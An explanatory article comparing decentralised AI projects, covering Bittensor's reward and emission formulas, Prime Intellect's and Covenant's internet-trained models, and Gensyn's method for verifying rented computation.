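# Bittensor compared with the ASI Alliance, Gensyn, Prime Intellect and Render

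## How Bittensor pays for AI work

Bittensor is a network that pays people in a digital currency, TAO, for AI work they do on their own computers. It is one of several projects that try to build or run AI on machines that no single company owns. All of them need to get useful work from strangers' computers even though some of the strangers will cheat. On Bittensor, participants score one another's work, and the scores determine their pay. Prime Intellect, a company, coordinates the training of language models on machines at many sites and publishes the models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Gensyn develops methods for checking that a remote machine carried out the computation a customer ordered. Render runs a market for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI and 3D graphics. The ASI Alliance merged the tokens of several older AI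 projects into one.

A token is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies and update by common rules, so that no keeper can alter it alone. Holders can sell tokens for ordinary money. On Bittensor they can also commit them to a participant as stake, which gives that participant's scores more weight. Joining is permissionless, meaning anyone who meets the technical requirements can take part without an organiser's approval. No contract or manager governs the work, so almost everything depends on the rule that turns work into pay.

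Jacob Steeves, whom Fortune (2025) describes as a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019 with Ala Shaabana. Its token, TAO, follows Bitcoin's supply rules. There can never be more than 21 million TAO, and the rate at which the network issues new tokens, called emission, halves as the total grows. Until 14 December 2025 the network issued one TAO every 12 seconds; since then it has issued half a TAO, or about 3,600 a day. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) valued a day's emission at roughly $1.2 million at March 2026 prices. Because new tokens fund miners' pay, miners can earn before anyone has bought their work. TAO holders bear the cost, because each new token dilutes their holdings.

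### From a miner's work to a miner's pay

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work. Maymin counted 128 of them in March 2026, each with room for up to 256 participants. A subnet's creator becomes its owner, sets the task and writes the scoring method. Miners do the task, and validators test and score their work.

The tasks vary widely between subnets, as *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet*, from the news site TAO Daily, shows. On the subnet Chutes, miners run trained models and score higher when they supply more bandwidth, provided they can prove that the model runs inside a protected area of the processor. On Lium, a miner's score depends on how many GPUs they offer, once the GPUs have passed a reliability test. Miners on another subnet trained Covenant-72B, a language model covered in the next section.

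Some work is easy to check because a validator can repeat it. In IOTA, a subnet for training models, a validator follows one miner, reruns part of that miner's training and measures how closely the two sets of intermediate results agree, according to the subnet's technical primer, *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025). Each score keeps its value for a fixed period and then drops to zero, so past good work does not pay for long. When a task has no repeatable answer, scoring depends more on the validators' judgement.

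By default the blockchain collects the scores every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, and combines them by a rule named Yuma Consensus. Write $W_{ij}$ for the score that validator $i$ gives miner $j$, with each validator's scores adding up to 1, and $S_i$ for the validator's share of the stake. The formulas in Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* begin with a cut score for each miner, the highest level that validators with at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the stake support:

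$$\overline{W}_j=\max\Bigl\{\,w:\ \sum_{i:\,W_{ij}\ge w} S_i\ \ge\ \kappa\Bigr\}$$

The blockchain lowers any score above that level to the level itself. It then adds up what remains, weighting each validator by stake, to get the miner's ranking $R_j$, and pays the miner a share $M_j$ in proportion:

$$\overline{W}_{ij}=\min(W_{ij},\overline{W}_j),\qquad R_j=\sum_i S_i\,\overline{W}_{ij},\qquad M_j=\frac{R_j}{\sum_k R_k}$$

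The default for $\kappa$ is one half. According to Bittensor's *kappa* page, only root governance can change it, so a subnet's owner cannot. Root governance involves the Triumvirate, three keyholders whose powers a later section describes.

Suppose validators A, B and C hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake. A and B divide their scores between miners 1 and 2. C gives its entire score to miner 3, which it may be running under another name.

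| | Stake | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Validator B | 35% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Validator C | 25% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cut score | | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ranking after the cut | | 0.375 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Share of pay without the cut | | 41.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| Share of pay with the cut | | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0% |

Only A supports a score of 0.6 for miner 1, and A holds 40% of the stake, less than the required half. A and B together support 0.5, so that becomes the cut score. For miner 3, the highest score backed by half the stake is zero, so C's vote has no effect. A plain stake-weighted average would have given miner 3 a quarter of the money.

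If C instead holds 55% of the stake, A 25% and B 20%, C alone has a majority. Only C supports a positive score for miner 3, but that is enough to set miner 3's cut score at 1. The cut scores for miners 1 and 2 fall to zero because only 45% of the stake supports them. Miner 3 therefore receives all the miners' pay. The calculation is the same in both cases and cannot distinguish the honest side from the dishonest one.

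Validators' pay depends on the same scores. A validator builds up a bond with each miner, equal to the validator's share of that miner's stake-weighted score, averaged over time. The validator then earns in proportion to its bonds and to what the miners earn. With the default settings, and once the averages have settled, A and B in the first case would get 53.3% and 46.7% of the validators' pay, and C would get nothing. In the second case C would get everything. So a validator makes money by scoring the way most of the stake is going to score. It can do this by testing carefully, but copying other validators takes less work. To make copying harder, Bittensor can seal scores until a set later time, so that copiers have only old scores to work from. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026), a release note, mentions this feature among the network's encryption tools.

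For a long time, a fixed 41% of each subnet's emission went to miners, 41% to validators and the people who stake with them, and 18% to the owner. In October 2026, according to Bittensor's *Releases*, an upgrade let each owner change the split once a week, with at most 33% for the owner, at most 50% for validators and at least 33% for miners. The original split remains the default and still applies to subnets whose owners haven't changed it.

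Actual payments do not always match these percentages. Part of the validators' share goes to people who stake TAO on the whole network ("root") rather than on one subnet. Bittensor's *Emissions* gives the example of the subnet Targon, where these stakers get 5.8% of the total, which leaves 35.2% for the subnet's validators and their other backers. Miners can lose far more, because if validators give their scores to an account that the subnet's owner controls, the blockchain withholds that pay and nobody who did any work receives it. The data service Taostats, in *The emission gate (spec 440)*, found on 27 July 2026 that 35 of 128 subnets were withholding all of their miners' pay and another 32 were withholding some of it.

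### How much each subnet has to pay out

Yuma Consensus divides money inside a subnet. A separate rule decides how much each subnet gets, and Bittensor has changed that rule several times.

At first, a committee called the root network, made up of the 64 validators with the most stake, set the percentage for each subnet. There were 32 subnets in 2024, when an earlier edition of Bittensor's *Emissions* described this system.

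On 13 February 2025, an upgrade named Dynamic TAO replaced the committee with a market. Each subnet got its own token, called alpha, and a pool in which anyone can exchange TAO for alpha. In the basic version of such a pool, the price of alpha is the TAO reserve divided by the alpha reserve, and a trade must leave the product of the two reserves unchanged. If a pool holds 1,000 TAO and 10,000 alpha, one alpha costs 0.1 TAO. Someone who puts in 100 TAO receives about 909 alpha and raises the price by 21%, to 0.121 TAO. In a pool ten times as large, the same 100 TAO would raise the price by about 2%. Under Dynamic TAO, subnet $i$ received the share $p_i/\sum_j p_j$ of new TAO, where $p_i$ is its alpha price. Miners, validators and owners now receive their pay in alpha, so the alpha price also determines what their pay is worth.

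Investors are expected to buy the alpha of subnets that do valuable work. It is unclear whether prices follow the value of the work, and some evidence suggests that they depend heavily on the size of the pool. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, followed prices from February 2025 to March 2026 and found that the alpha of the smallest third of subnets outperformed that of the largest third by about 1% a day. Maymin's explanation is that an equal sum of new TAO moves the price more in a small pool. Consistent with this, the gap narrowed from 1.17% to 0.51% a day after emission halved. However, Maymin assumes that the new TAO is used to buy alpha. According to Bittensor's documentation, the network ordinarily adds both tokens to a pool at the current price, which leaves the price unchanged, so the proof applies only to emission that somebody spends on alpha.

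From November 2025 to June 2026, Bittensor used a different rule, Taoflow, which allocated emission based on a moving average of the TAO flowing into each subnet minus the TAO flowing out. A subnet with no net inflow would get nothing. According to *Proposed Emissions Changes* in the newsletter TAO Times, the aim was to reward subnets that held on to TAO and cut emission to idle ones. Owners adapted quickly. The trading firm FalconX reported in *State of Bittensor* that Chutes and Lium were spending all or most of their revenue on buying their own alpha, which counted as inflow. Paying miners had become a disadvantage because miners who sell their alpha cause an outflow. On 16 April 2026, 67 of 128 subnets were withholding at least 99% of miners' pay. FalconX asked how those miners were earning anything and whether Bittensor had been overpaying. TAO Daily describes a cruder method, in which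 the owner of several subnets could buy into one, collect the extra emission, sell, move the money to the next, and come back once the sale had faded from the average.

Prices returned in June 2026, as Bittensor's *Emission* records, now with a penalty for withholding miners' pay. For a few weeks the formula also contained a "root proportion", which shrinks as a subnet's supply of alpha grows and so favoured young subnets. TAO Daily presented that as a deliberate help to newcomers. The V431 release in July removed it, on the ground that it put older subnets at a disadvantage, as Arbos explains. (The same release made the ownership of a subnet contestable through conviction, a score for locking up alpha, which a later section covers.) What remained was

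$$\text{share}_i=\frac{p_i\,(1-b_i)}{\sum_j p_j\,(1-b_j)}$$

where $p_i$ is a moving average of the alpha price and $b_i$ is the fraction of miners' pay that the subnet has just withheld. For a new subnet the average moves very slowly. Its speed starts near zero and reaches half the normal rate after about four weeks, so a burst of buying at the launch brings in little emission.

The formula did not stay the last word even for that month. Bittensor's developers objected that a subnet nobody used still collected a slice of every block, and that this income had pushed the cost of a place on the network to about 1,300 TAO. Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) therefore put a gate behind the price rule. If $s$ is a subnet's share under the formula above and $\theta$ is a bar, the gate multiplies $s$ by

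$$\frac{s^3}{s^3+\theta^3}$$

and the network then scales all the results so that they add up to 100% again. Before that scaling, a subnet exactly at the bar keeps half its share, one at twice the bar keeps 89%, and one at half the bar keeps 11%. Bittensor projected that the top eight subnets would go from 32.8% to 52.7% of emission, and that the 94 subnets below the bar would drop from 38.4% to 12.5%.

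The gate was stricter in practice than the projection, which had placed the bar at about the 33rd subnet. On 27 July, Taostats measured it at the 18th. The gap probably arose because the projection had used prices alone and the penalty for withholding had already removed dozens of subnets from the count. Subnets below the bar attracted about 38% of demand and received about 10% of emission. The current rules in Bittensor's *Emissions* set the bar directly at the 32nd-highest share.

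None of these formulas measures how good the AI work is. Validators judge quality within each subnet, but it affects how much a subnet earns compared with other subnets only to the extent that people who buy alpha notice it and care, so a subnet with excellent miners and few investors earns little.

### Does the pay follow quality?

Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun's *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) uses 6.66 million daily blockchain records of 121,567 wallets (accounts that hold tokens). The records cover all 64 subnets that existed at the time and run from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, so they have an interest in how Bittensor is judged. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In over half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake.

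Lui and Sun also compared participants' rewards with their stake and performance scores. Among miners, reward correlated with stake at 0.50 to 0.80, but with the performance score, called "trust", at only 0.10 to 0.30. Among validators, reward correlated with stake at 0.80 to 0.95, but this is by design. They concluded that the network pays for stake much more than for quality.

That conclusion is weak for miners, because trust measured how far validators agreed about a miner, not the quality of the miner's work. Trust, which Bittensor no longer computes, was the ratio of a miner's ranking after the cut to its ranking before. In the example above, miners 1 and 2 both have a trust of 0.90, yet one earns a quarter more than the other. A miner that every validator gave the same terrible score would have a trust of 1, the maximum. There is therefore little reason to expect trust to follow pay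 closely, even on a subnet that rewards quality perfectly.

Miners with more stake tend to earn more, but the reason is unclear. Lui and Sun infer that a miner's own stake drives its earnings, yet the payment formula in their appendix includes only validators' scores and validators' stake. Earnings may well drive stake instead. Maymin notes that miners often put their earnings back into the subnet as stake, which would leave the highest earners holding the most. Correlations over the whole period cannot separate the two explanations.

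The 90% figure also needs correcting. It pools validators, who need stake, with miners, who mostly do not, and including so many wallets with almost no stake inflates the top 1%'s share. Among validators alone, the top 1% hold about 66% of the stake in the median subnet, according to the study's own tables. If the limit of 256 participants per subnet applied throughout, 64 subnets could hold 16,384 wallets at any one time. The study includes more than seven times that number, so it must have added up wallets that came and went over two years.

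The Herfindahl–Hirschman index in the same tables is a better guide. It is the sum of the squares of all holders' shares, so small wallets hardly affect it. Its median for validators was 0.06, the same as for about 17 equal holders. Nine of those would make a majority, which is still a small group, and fewer would be enough if some were larger than others. The example of validator C, at 55%, shows what a majority can do. Lui and Sun propose to cap the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile. In their simulation, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. Where anyone can open another wallet, a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting its stake among several.

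All of this describes Bittensor before Dynamic TAO, because Lui and Sun deliberately ended their data the day before it launched. A validator's weight on a subnet now comes from that subnet's alpha plus TAO on root, counted at 18% of its value, so a majority on one subnet no longer depends on the same holdings as a majority on another. The old percentages therefore don't show whether today's are higher or lower.

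## Training models over the internet at Prime Intellect and on Bittensor

Most of the work that Bittensor's subnets pay for fits on one miner's machine, but training a large language model takes many machines, which must keep their copies of the model in agreement. In a data centre, each machine processes its own share of the text and works out how the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change. It sends that change, called the gradient, to the other machines before any of them takes the next step. Special cables between the servers carry up to 3.2 terabits a second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, roughly 50,000 times less. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at home upload speed, training a model with 671 billion parameters would require about eight days of communication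 for every step and 5,000 years for the whole run.

The usual remedy is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, every site starts from the same parameters $\theta$ and trains alone for many steps, ending with its own version $\theta_i$. The difference between the two is the site's pseudo-gradient. The $k$ sites then average their pseudo-gradients:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\theta-\theta_i)$$

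Each site adjusts the old parameters by this average, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds, so they all start the next round with the same model. If a round lasts 500 steps, the sites communicate 500 times less often. They can also shrink each message by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest ones.

The model loses some quality because the sites' copies of it diverge while the sites work alone. Epoch AI estimates from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to reach the same result.

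### Prime Intellect's models

Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to pre-train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, here 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The run lasted from 10 October to 22 November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how 30 contributors supplied servers on three continents. Up to 14 servers ran at a time, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each server trained alone for 100 steps, which took 38 minutes, and then sent its pseudo-gradient with every number cut from 32 bits to 8. The less frequent exchanges and lower precision together reduced traffic 400-fold. When all the servers were in the United States, the exchange took a median of 103 seconds and the GPUs spent 96% of their time computing.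 When the servers were spread around the world, it took a median of 469 seconds and the GPUs spent 83% of their time computing.

Servers could join or leave during the run, but training paused while a newcomer downloaded the current model, and when 4 of 12 servers dropped out at once, the team went back to an earlier saved copy. The finished model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. That was slightly better than Meta's LLaMA-7B, which was trained on the same number of tokens in one place, and well below LLaMA-13B. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model of the same period that used a similar amount of computation. The low score is therefore probably due more to the small amount of computation than to the distance between the servers.

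Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited "anyone" to contribute through the company's platform, but all the servers belonged to one private network. The system averaged the servers' updates, giving each the same weight. Jaghouar and colleagues describe no test for a bad update, so an organiser can run training this way only with contributors it trusts.

INTELLECT-2, from May 2025, used reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) started from QwQ-32B, an existing open model with 32 billion parameters, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. In each round, contributors' machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems. A trusted cluster then adjusted the model to make the better answers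 more likely and sent out the new version.

This kind of training suits slow connections much better. The contributors did not need to communicate with one another, and generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as updating the model, so they could do most of the work. Each new 62-gigabyte version of the model took 14 minutes on average to reach everyone. In the meantime, the contributors kept working with a version at least two steps old. In tests on a much smaller model, a delay of up to four steps did no visible harm. A machine with four RTX 3090s, a graphics card made for gaming, was enough to take part, according to Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*.

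Contributors could cheat by running a smaller, cheaper model, so Prime Intellect uses TOPLOC to check their work. While the model generates text, the contributor's machine records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A trusted validator later runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because a model can process all the tokens at once but must generate them one by one. The comparison tolerates the small numerical differences between types of GPU but detects a different model or a more coarsely rounded copy of the correct one. Contributors don't know which answers a validator will check, so checking a random sample is enough.

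A cheat could still have a small model write the answer, then run the large model over it to get valid fingerprints. Validators therefore also checked whether the large model would plausibly have produced those words. They rejected answers cut short to save work, and a formula based on each contributor's address assigned the problems so nobody could pick easy ones. Anyone caught cheating was expelled and penalised. The checks still seem to leave a gap, because contributors' machines also marked the answers, and the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues list confirm only that the marks lie within the permitted range. Someone who ran the right model but lied about the marks might have gone undetected.

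The resulting model was barely better than the one it started from. It scored 78.8% on a mathematics competition, up from 76.6%, and 67.8% on a programming test, up from 66.1%, but it did slightly worse at following instructions. It also failed to learn its second task, keeping its reasoning to a length the user asks for. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to QwQ-32B's earlier training, which already included a lot of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI counts more than 800 participating machines. The acknowledgements list 18 contributors, eight of whom had already supplied servers for INTELLECT-1.

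Prime Intellect went back to conventional infrastructure with INTELLECT-3 in November 2025. The model has more than 100 billion parameters, and the company again used reinforcement learning in which generating answers and updating the model run side by side. Epoch AI notes that the run was centralised, so it used no outsiders' machines. INTELLECT-3 was still the newest INTELLECT model in Prime Intellect's list of announcements as of June 2026. Judging by the titles in that list, the last project to pool outsiders' computers was SYNTHETIC-2, a collection of four million model-written solutions, in July 2025.

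### What Prime Intellect sells

The business changed in the same way. In April 2024 the company raised $5.5 million for a "decentralized research platform" (Rowe, 2024, *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*). Its early plan included giving people who lent computing power a share in the ownership of the models they helped to train.

Today Prime Intellect mostly sells tools and computing power to other companies. Customers rent GPUs, use reinforcement learning to train models for their own purposes, run the trained models, and test them in sandboxes (isolated environments where a program can do no damage). Its funding announcement, *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, reports more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue. Radical Ventures led the investment in July 2026, and Nvidia's venture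 arm took part. Axios (2026) reported a valuation of $1 billion.

Prime Intellect does not use its own models for all of its work. In October 2026 it used more than 2,000 AI agents to rewrite Prime Agent, its coding tool. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GLM-5.3, another developer's model.

Prime Intellect's protocol, the software that registers contributors and assigns them tasks, uses a blockchain. During INTELLECT-2 this was a testnet, a trial blockchain whose tokens have no market value. The July 2026 funding announcement mentions neither the protocol nor a token, and none of the titles of the announcements listed up to June mentions a token launch. There is therefore no sign of a live token, and the company appears to get its money from customers and investors, whereas Bittensor's miners are paid in newly issued tokens.

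### Covenant-72B

The largest model to come out of Bittensor is Covenant-72B, from March 2026. Its developer, Covenant AI, has since left the network. Miners on Subnet 3 pre-trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text and earned the subnet's crypto tokens in return. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) addresses two problems with training this way. Each exchange involved far more data than for INTELLECT-1, because the model was seven times the size, and the miners were strangers whose contributions couldn't be trusted.

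For the exchange they used SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo. A miner trains alone for 30 steps and then divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers. From each block the miner sends only the 64 largest. A number takes 2 bits after rounding, plus 12 bits to mark its position in the block, where it would have taken 32 bits unrounded. The saving is

$$\frac{4096\times 32}{64\times(2+12)}\approx 146$$

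Each miner keeps the part of its pseudo-gradient that it doesn't send, shrinks it by 5% and adds it to the next round's pseudo-gradient, so a small change that keeps pointing in the same direction eventually grows large enough to send. Because the miners also communicate only once every 30 steps, total traffic is about 4,400 times lower than if they exchanged full gradients at every step, compared with a 400-fold reduction for INTELLECT-1.

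A scoring system named Gauntlet dealt with the strangers. A validator takes a small batch of text and measures the model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts that text, before and after applying miner $i$'s compressed pseudo-gradient $\widehat{\Delta}_i$. In simplified form, with $\alpha$ for the size of the adjustment, the miner's score is

$$\text{LossScore}_i=L(\theta)-L(\theta-\alpha\widehat{\Delta}_i)$$

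An update gets a positive score if it helps the model. Testing every miner in every round would take a lot of computation, so the validator tests a few at a time and keeps a running rating of each, like a chess rating. It also runs quicker checks on every miner, such as whether the miner's copy of the model is up to date.

The loss also helps to expose copying. Each miner has an assigned portion of the training text, and an update from a miner who trained on that portion should improve the model more on it than on other text. A copied update should have no such advantage, and the validator gives a negative score to any update that helps more on the other text. Gauntlet also scales the updates against their median size, so that one very large update cannot dominate the rest.

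At most 20 miners could contribute to a round. On average, 24.4 submitted an update and the validator used 16.9. Since 16.9 is below the limit, the validator must have rejected many submissions for poor quality. At least 70 different network accounts contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a minimum because accounts can change hands, but one operator can also hold several accounts, so there may have been fewer than 70 separate people or firms.

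On MMLU without worked examples, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, compared with 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. This is a big advance on earlier models trained over the internet. The comparison with LLaMA-2 is less impressive because that model dates from 2023 and beat Covenant-72B on five of the seven tests, although it was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B also finished its pre-training on higher-quality text that included instructions, code and mathematics, and Lidin and colleagues accept that differences in data make the comparison uncontrolled.

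They also report that the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time, with 20 minutes of training followed by an exchange of about 70 seconds. They calculate 82.1% for INTELLECT-1. The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds they give, which are at most 500 megabits a second down and 110 up for each node. A compressed pseudo-gradient for a model this size is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits a second would take over two minutes, and downloading the pseudo-gradients of 19 other miners at 500 megabits a second would take ten minutes.

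The figures come much closer if the limits apply to each of a miner's eight GPUs. The upload would then take 18 seconds and the downloads 75. Lidin and colleagues quote a 12-second exchange for an earlier model with 8 billion parameters, which also fits this reading better, but they do not confirm that the limits are per GPU. If so, a miner needed a connection of about 4 gigabits a second, which is faster than "commodity internet" suggests.

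### Who could take part

Lidin and colleagues criticise earlier projects, including INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter model Consilience, for admitting only "whitelisted" participants, meaning those an organiser had approved. Prime Intellect never used the term, but it seems fair for INTELLECT-1, given the private network and lack of checks.

Their abstract applies this criticism to every earlier model trained across the globe, which is wrong. Ten months earlier, INTELLECT-2 had let anyone with suitable hardware generate answers. A Prime Intellect server sent each new machine an invitation, but did so automatically once the machine had registered. The criticism holds if it covers only pre-training, or if it means that outsiders never changed the model directly, since INTELLECT-2's trusted cluster made every update.

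| | Parameters | Work done on scattered machines | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Pre-training | Contributors on a private network |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Generating answers | Anyone with suitable GPUs |
| INTELLECT-3 (2025) | Over 100 billion | None | No outsiders |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Pre-training | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs |

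Anyone could try to contribute to Covenant without permission, so "permissionless" is accurate in the sense used here, but few could afford to. Every miner needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which are data-centre equipment, whereas four gaming cards had been enough for INTELLECT-2. Miners also had to put their updates in storage rented from one company, Cloudflare, so that the others could download them, and the validator decided whose updates went into the model. Prime Intellect's system also depended on central machines. The company ran the servers that assigned tasks and distributed the model, which Jaghouar and colleagues list as a limitation they intended to remove.

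INTELLECT-2 admitted people with cheap hardware because a validator can check the work it gave them by repeating it. Covenant gave strangers the harder job of changing the model itself, and had to judge their work by its effect on the loss. This tests honesty less directly than TOPLOC's fingerprints do, since an update can lower the loss on a small batch of text and still contain something unwanted.

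### How far behind the frontier

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. That gives about $4.8\times10^{23}$ operations for Covenant-72B and $6\times10^{22}$ for INTELLECT-1. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which was then still in training, falls within Epoch AI's range for those internet-trained models, so it did not close the gap.

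The network that trained Covenant-72B may have been smaller than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated its speed at $9\times10^{17}$ useful operations a second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. The settings that Lidin and colleagues report imply a much lower speed. Twenty miners, each handling 192 passages of 2,048 tokens at each of 30 steps, process 236 million tokens in a round of about 21 minutes. By the same six-operations rule, that is roughly $8\times10^{16}$ operations a second, nearly 4,000 times less than the data centre.

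Since 2020, the computation used in the largest internet training projects has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends continued, these projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will have enough money and machines. It considers two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could at its peak have supplied about $2\times10^{25}$ operations in 100 days, around 40 times what Covenant-72B used. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a data centre able to train a model with $3\times10^{27}$ operations. Based on these precedents, Epoch AI expects the fast growth to last three to six years and does not expect internet training to reach the frontier this decade. It regards slow connections as a smaller obstacle, because developers have not yet combined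 all the known ways of saving bandwidth.

The size of current models may be a bigger difficulty than that suggests. M4, the newest model from the Chinese company MiniMax, has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses only 66 billion of them for any one token, so it does slightly less arithmetic per token than Covenant-72B. With SparseLoCo, though, every miner holds the whole model and exchanges updates for all of it. At Covenant's rate of compression, each miner would have to send about 75 gigabytes a round, and the parameters alone, at the usual 16 bits each, would not fit in the memory of eight B200s. One way around this is to split the model itself between sites, which the company Pluralis Research has done with a model of about 8 billion parameters.

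The gap also matters for governments, because many proposals for overseeing AI rely on frontier training happening in a few very large data centres, which are easy to find. Epoch AI argues that internet training limits what such rules can cover, since developers could train models up to a certain size without a large data centre. With the gap at about 1,000-fold, that size is still far below that of the models regulators worry about most, but it rises as the networks grow and as the same amount of computation produces a more capable model.

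## How Gensyn checks computing work and how Render sells it

Someone who rents a stranger's computer to train a model gets back a file of numbers that looks much the same whether or not the machine did the work. The provider might stop training early or maliciously plant a hidden behaviour in the model. Rerunning the whole job would expose either problem but double the cost, and most customers rent because they lack the machines to run it themselves.

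Cryptography can solve this. A provider can attach a mathematical proof that it ran the program correctly, and anyone can check the proof quickly. But producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program, according to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025). For a neural network with 125 million parameters, proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes.

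Gensyn developed most of Verde, its method for checking computing work. The customer gives the same job to two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee finds the first operation where their calculations differ and recomputes only that one. The customer still pays for the job twice because both providers run all of it, but Verde removes the need for a trusted third party with enough computing power to settle disputes by rerunning the whole job. It also works with more than two providers, and only one of them has to be honest, while a majority vote needs most of them to be honest.

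### Finding the false step

During training, each provider saves copies of the model at intervals and computes a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if any number in the copy changes. Suppose a job has 8,000 training steps, the providers save 20 copies, one every 400 steps, and they return different models. They then send the referee their hashes, which agree up to step 2,800 and differ at step 3,200.

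Both providers now rerun those 400 steps, this time saving a copy every 20 steps. The hashes agree at step 3,060 and differ at 3,080. The providers rerun those 20 steps, saving every one, and the first difference turns up at step 3,072. Each has repeated 420 steps, or 5.25% of the job. With $N$ copies at each level, the repeated share is at most

$$\frac1N+\frac1{N^2}+\frac1{N^3}+\dots=\frac1{N-1}$$

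Saving 100 copies instead of 20 would cut it to about 1%, but the copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would then take up several terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

A training step is a long chain of operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers (matrices). For step 3,072, each provider sends a hash for every operation, covering the kind of operation, its inputs and its outputs. Suppose the lists first differ at operation 1,904. If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks it up in the customer's specification. If they disagree about the inputs, the referee traces these back to an earlier operation or saved copy that both had agreed on. The referee has to do a calculation only if they agree on the inputs but differ on the output, and that takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

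A provider cannot change its account of the step during the dispute, because the hash of each saved copy already combines the hashes of all the operations in the step that produced it.

The check depends on at least one provider being honest. If both return the same wrong model, there is no dispute and the customer accepts the model. Arun and colleagues therefore want a large supply of providers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they rented from the same data centre. On a network open to anyone, one person could also register as both providers.

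### Making different GPUs agree

Verde assumes that two honest providers get numbers that are identical to the last bit. Ordinary GPUs don't guarantee this, because they round after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ comes to 0, since the 1 is lost in rounding, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ comes to 1. GPUs split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different GPU models split them differently. Without a fix, the referee would wrongly find a false step in almost every honest job.

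Gensyn's fix is RepOps, a library of reproducible operators that add numbers in the same fixed order on every GPU. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum, $C_{ij}=\sum_k A_{ik}B_{kj}$. The GPU can compute different entries in any order, or all at once, but RepOps adds the terms within each entry one after another, which leaves some of the processors idle. The table shows how much longer RepOps takes than PyTorch, the standard software.

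| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (light fine-tuning only) |

The paper's measurements show an overhead of about 35% on a T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090 for large matrix multiplications alone, although its introduction gives a figure below 30%.

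Both providers bear the slowdown, so training the 1-billion-parameter Llama under Verde takes about 3.3 times the normal computation on an A100 and 9.5 times on a T4. The T4 figure is just under the tenfold limit that Arun and colleagues give, and both are a tiny fraction of the computation a cryptographic proof would take. The comparison somewhat favors RepOps, though, because the 2025 version worked only in 32-bit precision and on one GPU at a time, and PyTorch ran under the same restrictions. Developers now usually train in 16 bits, which is faster, and spread large models over many GPUs.

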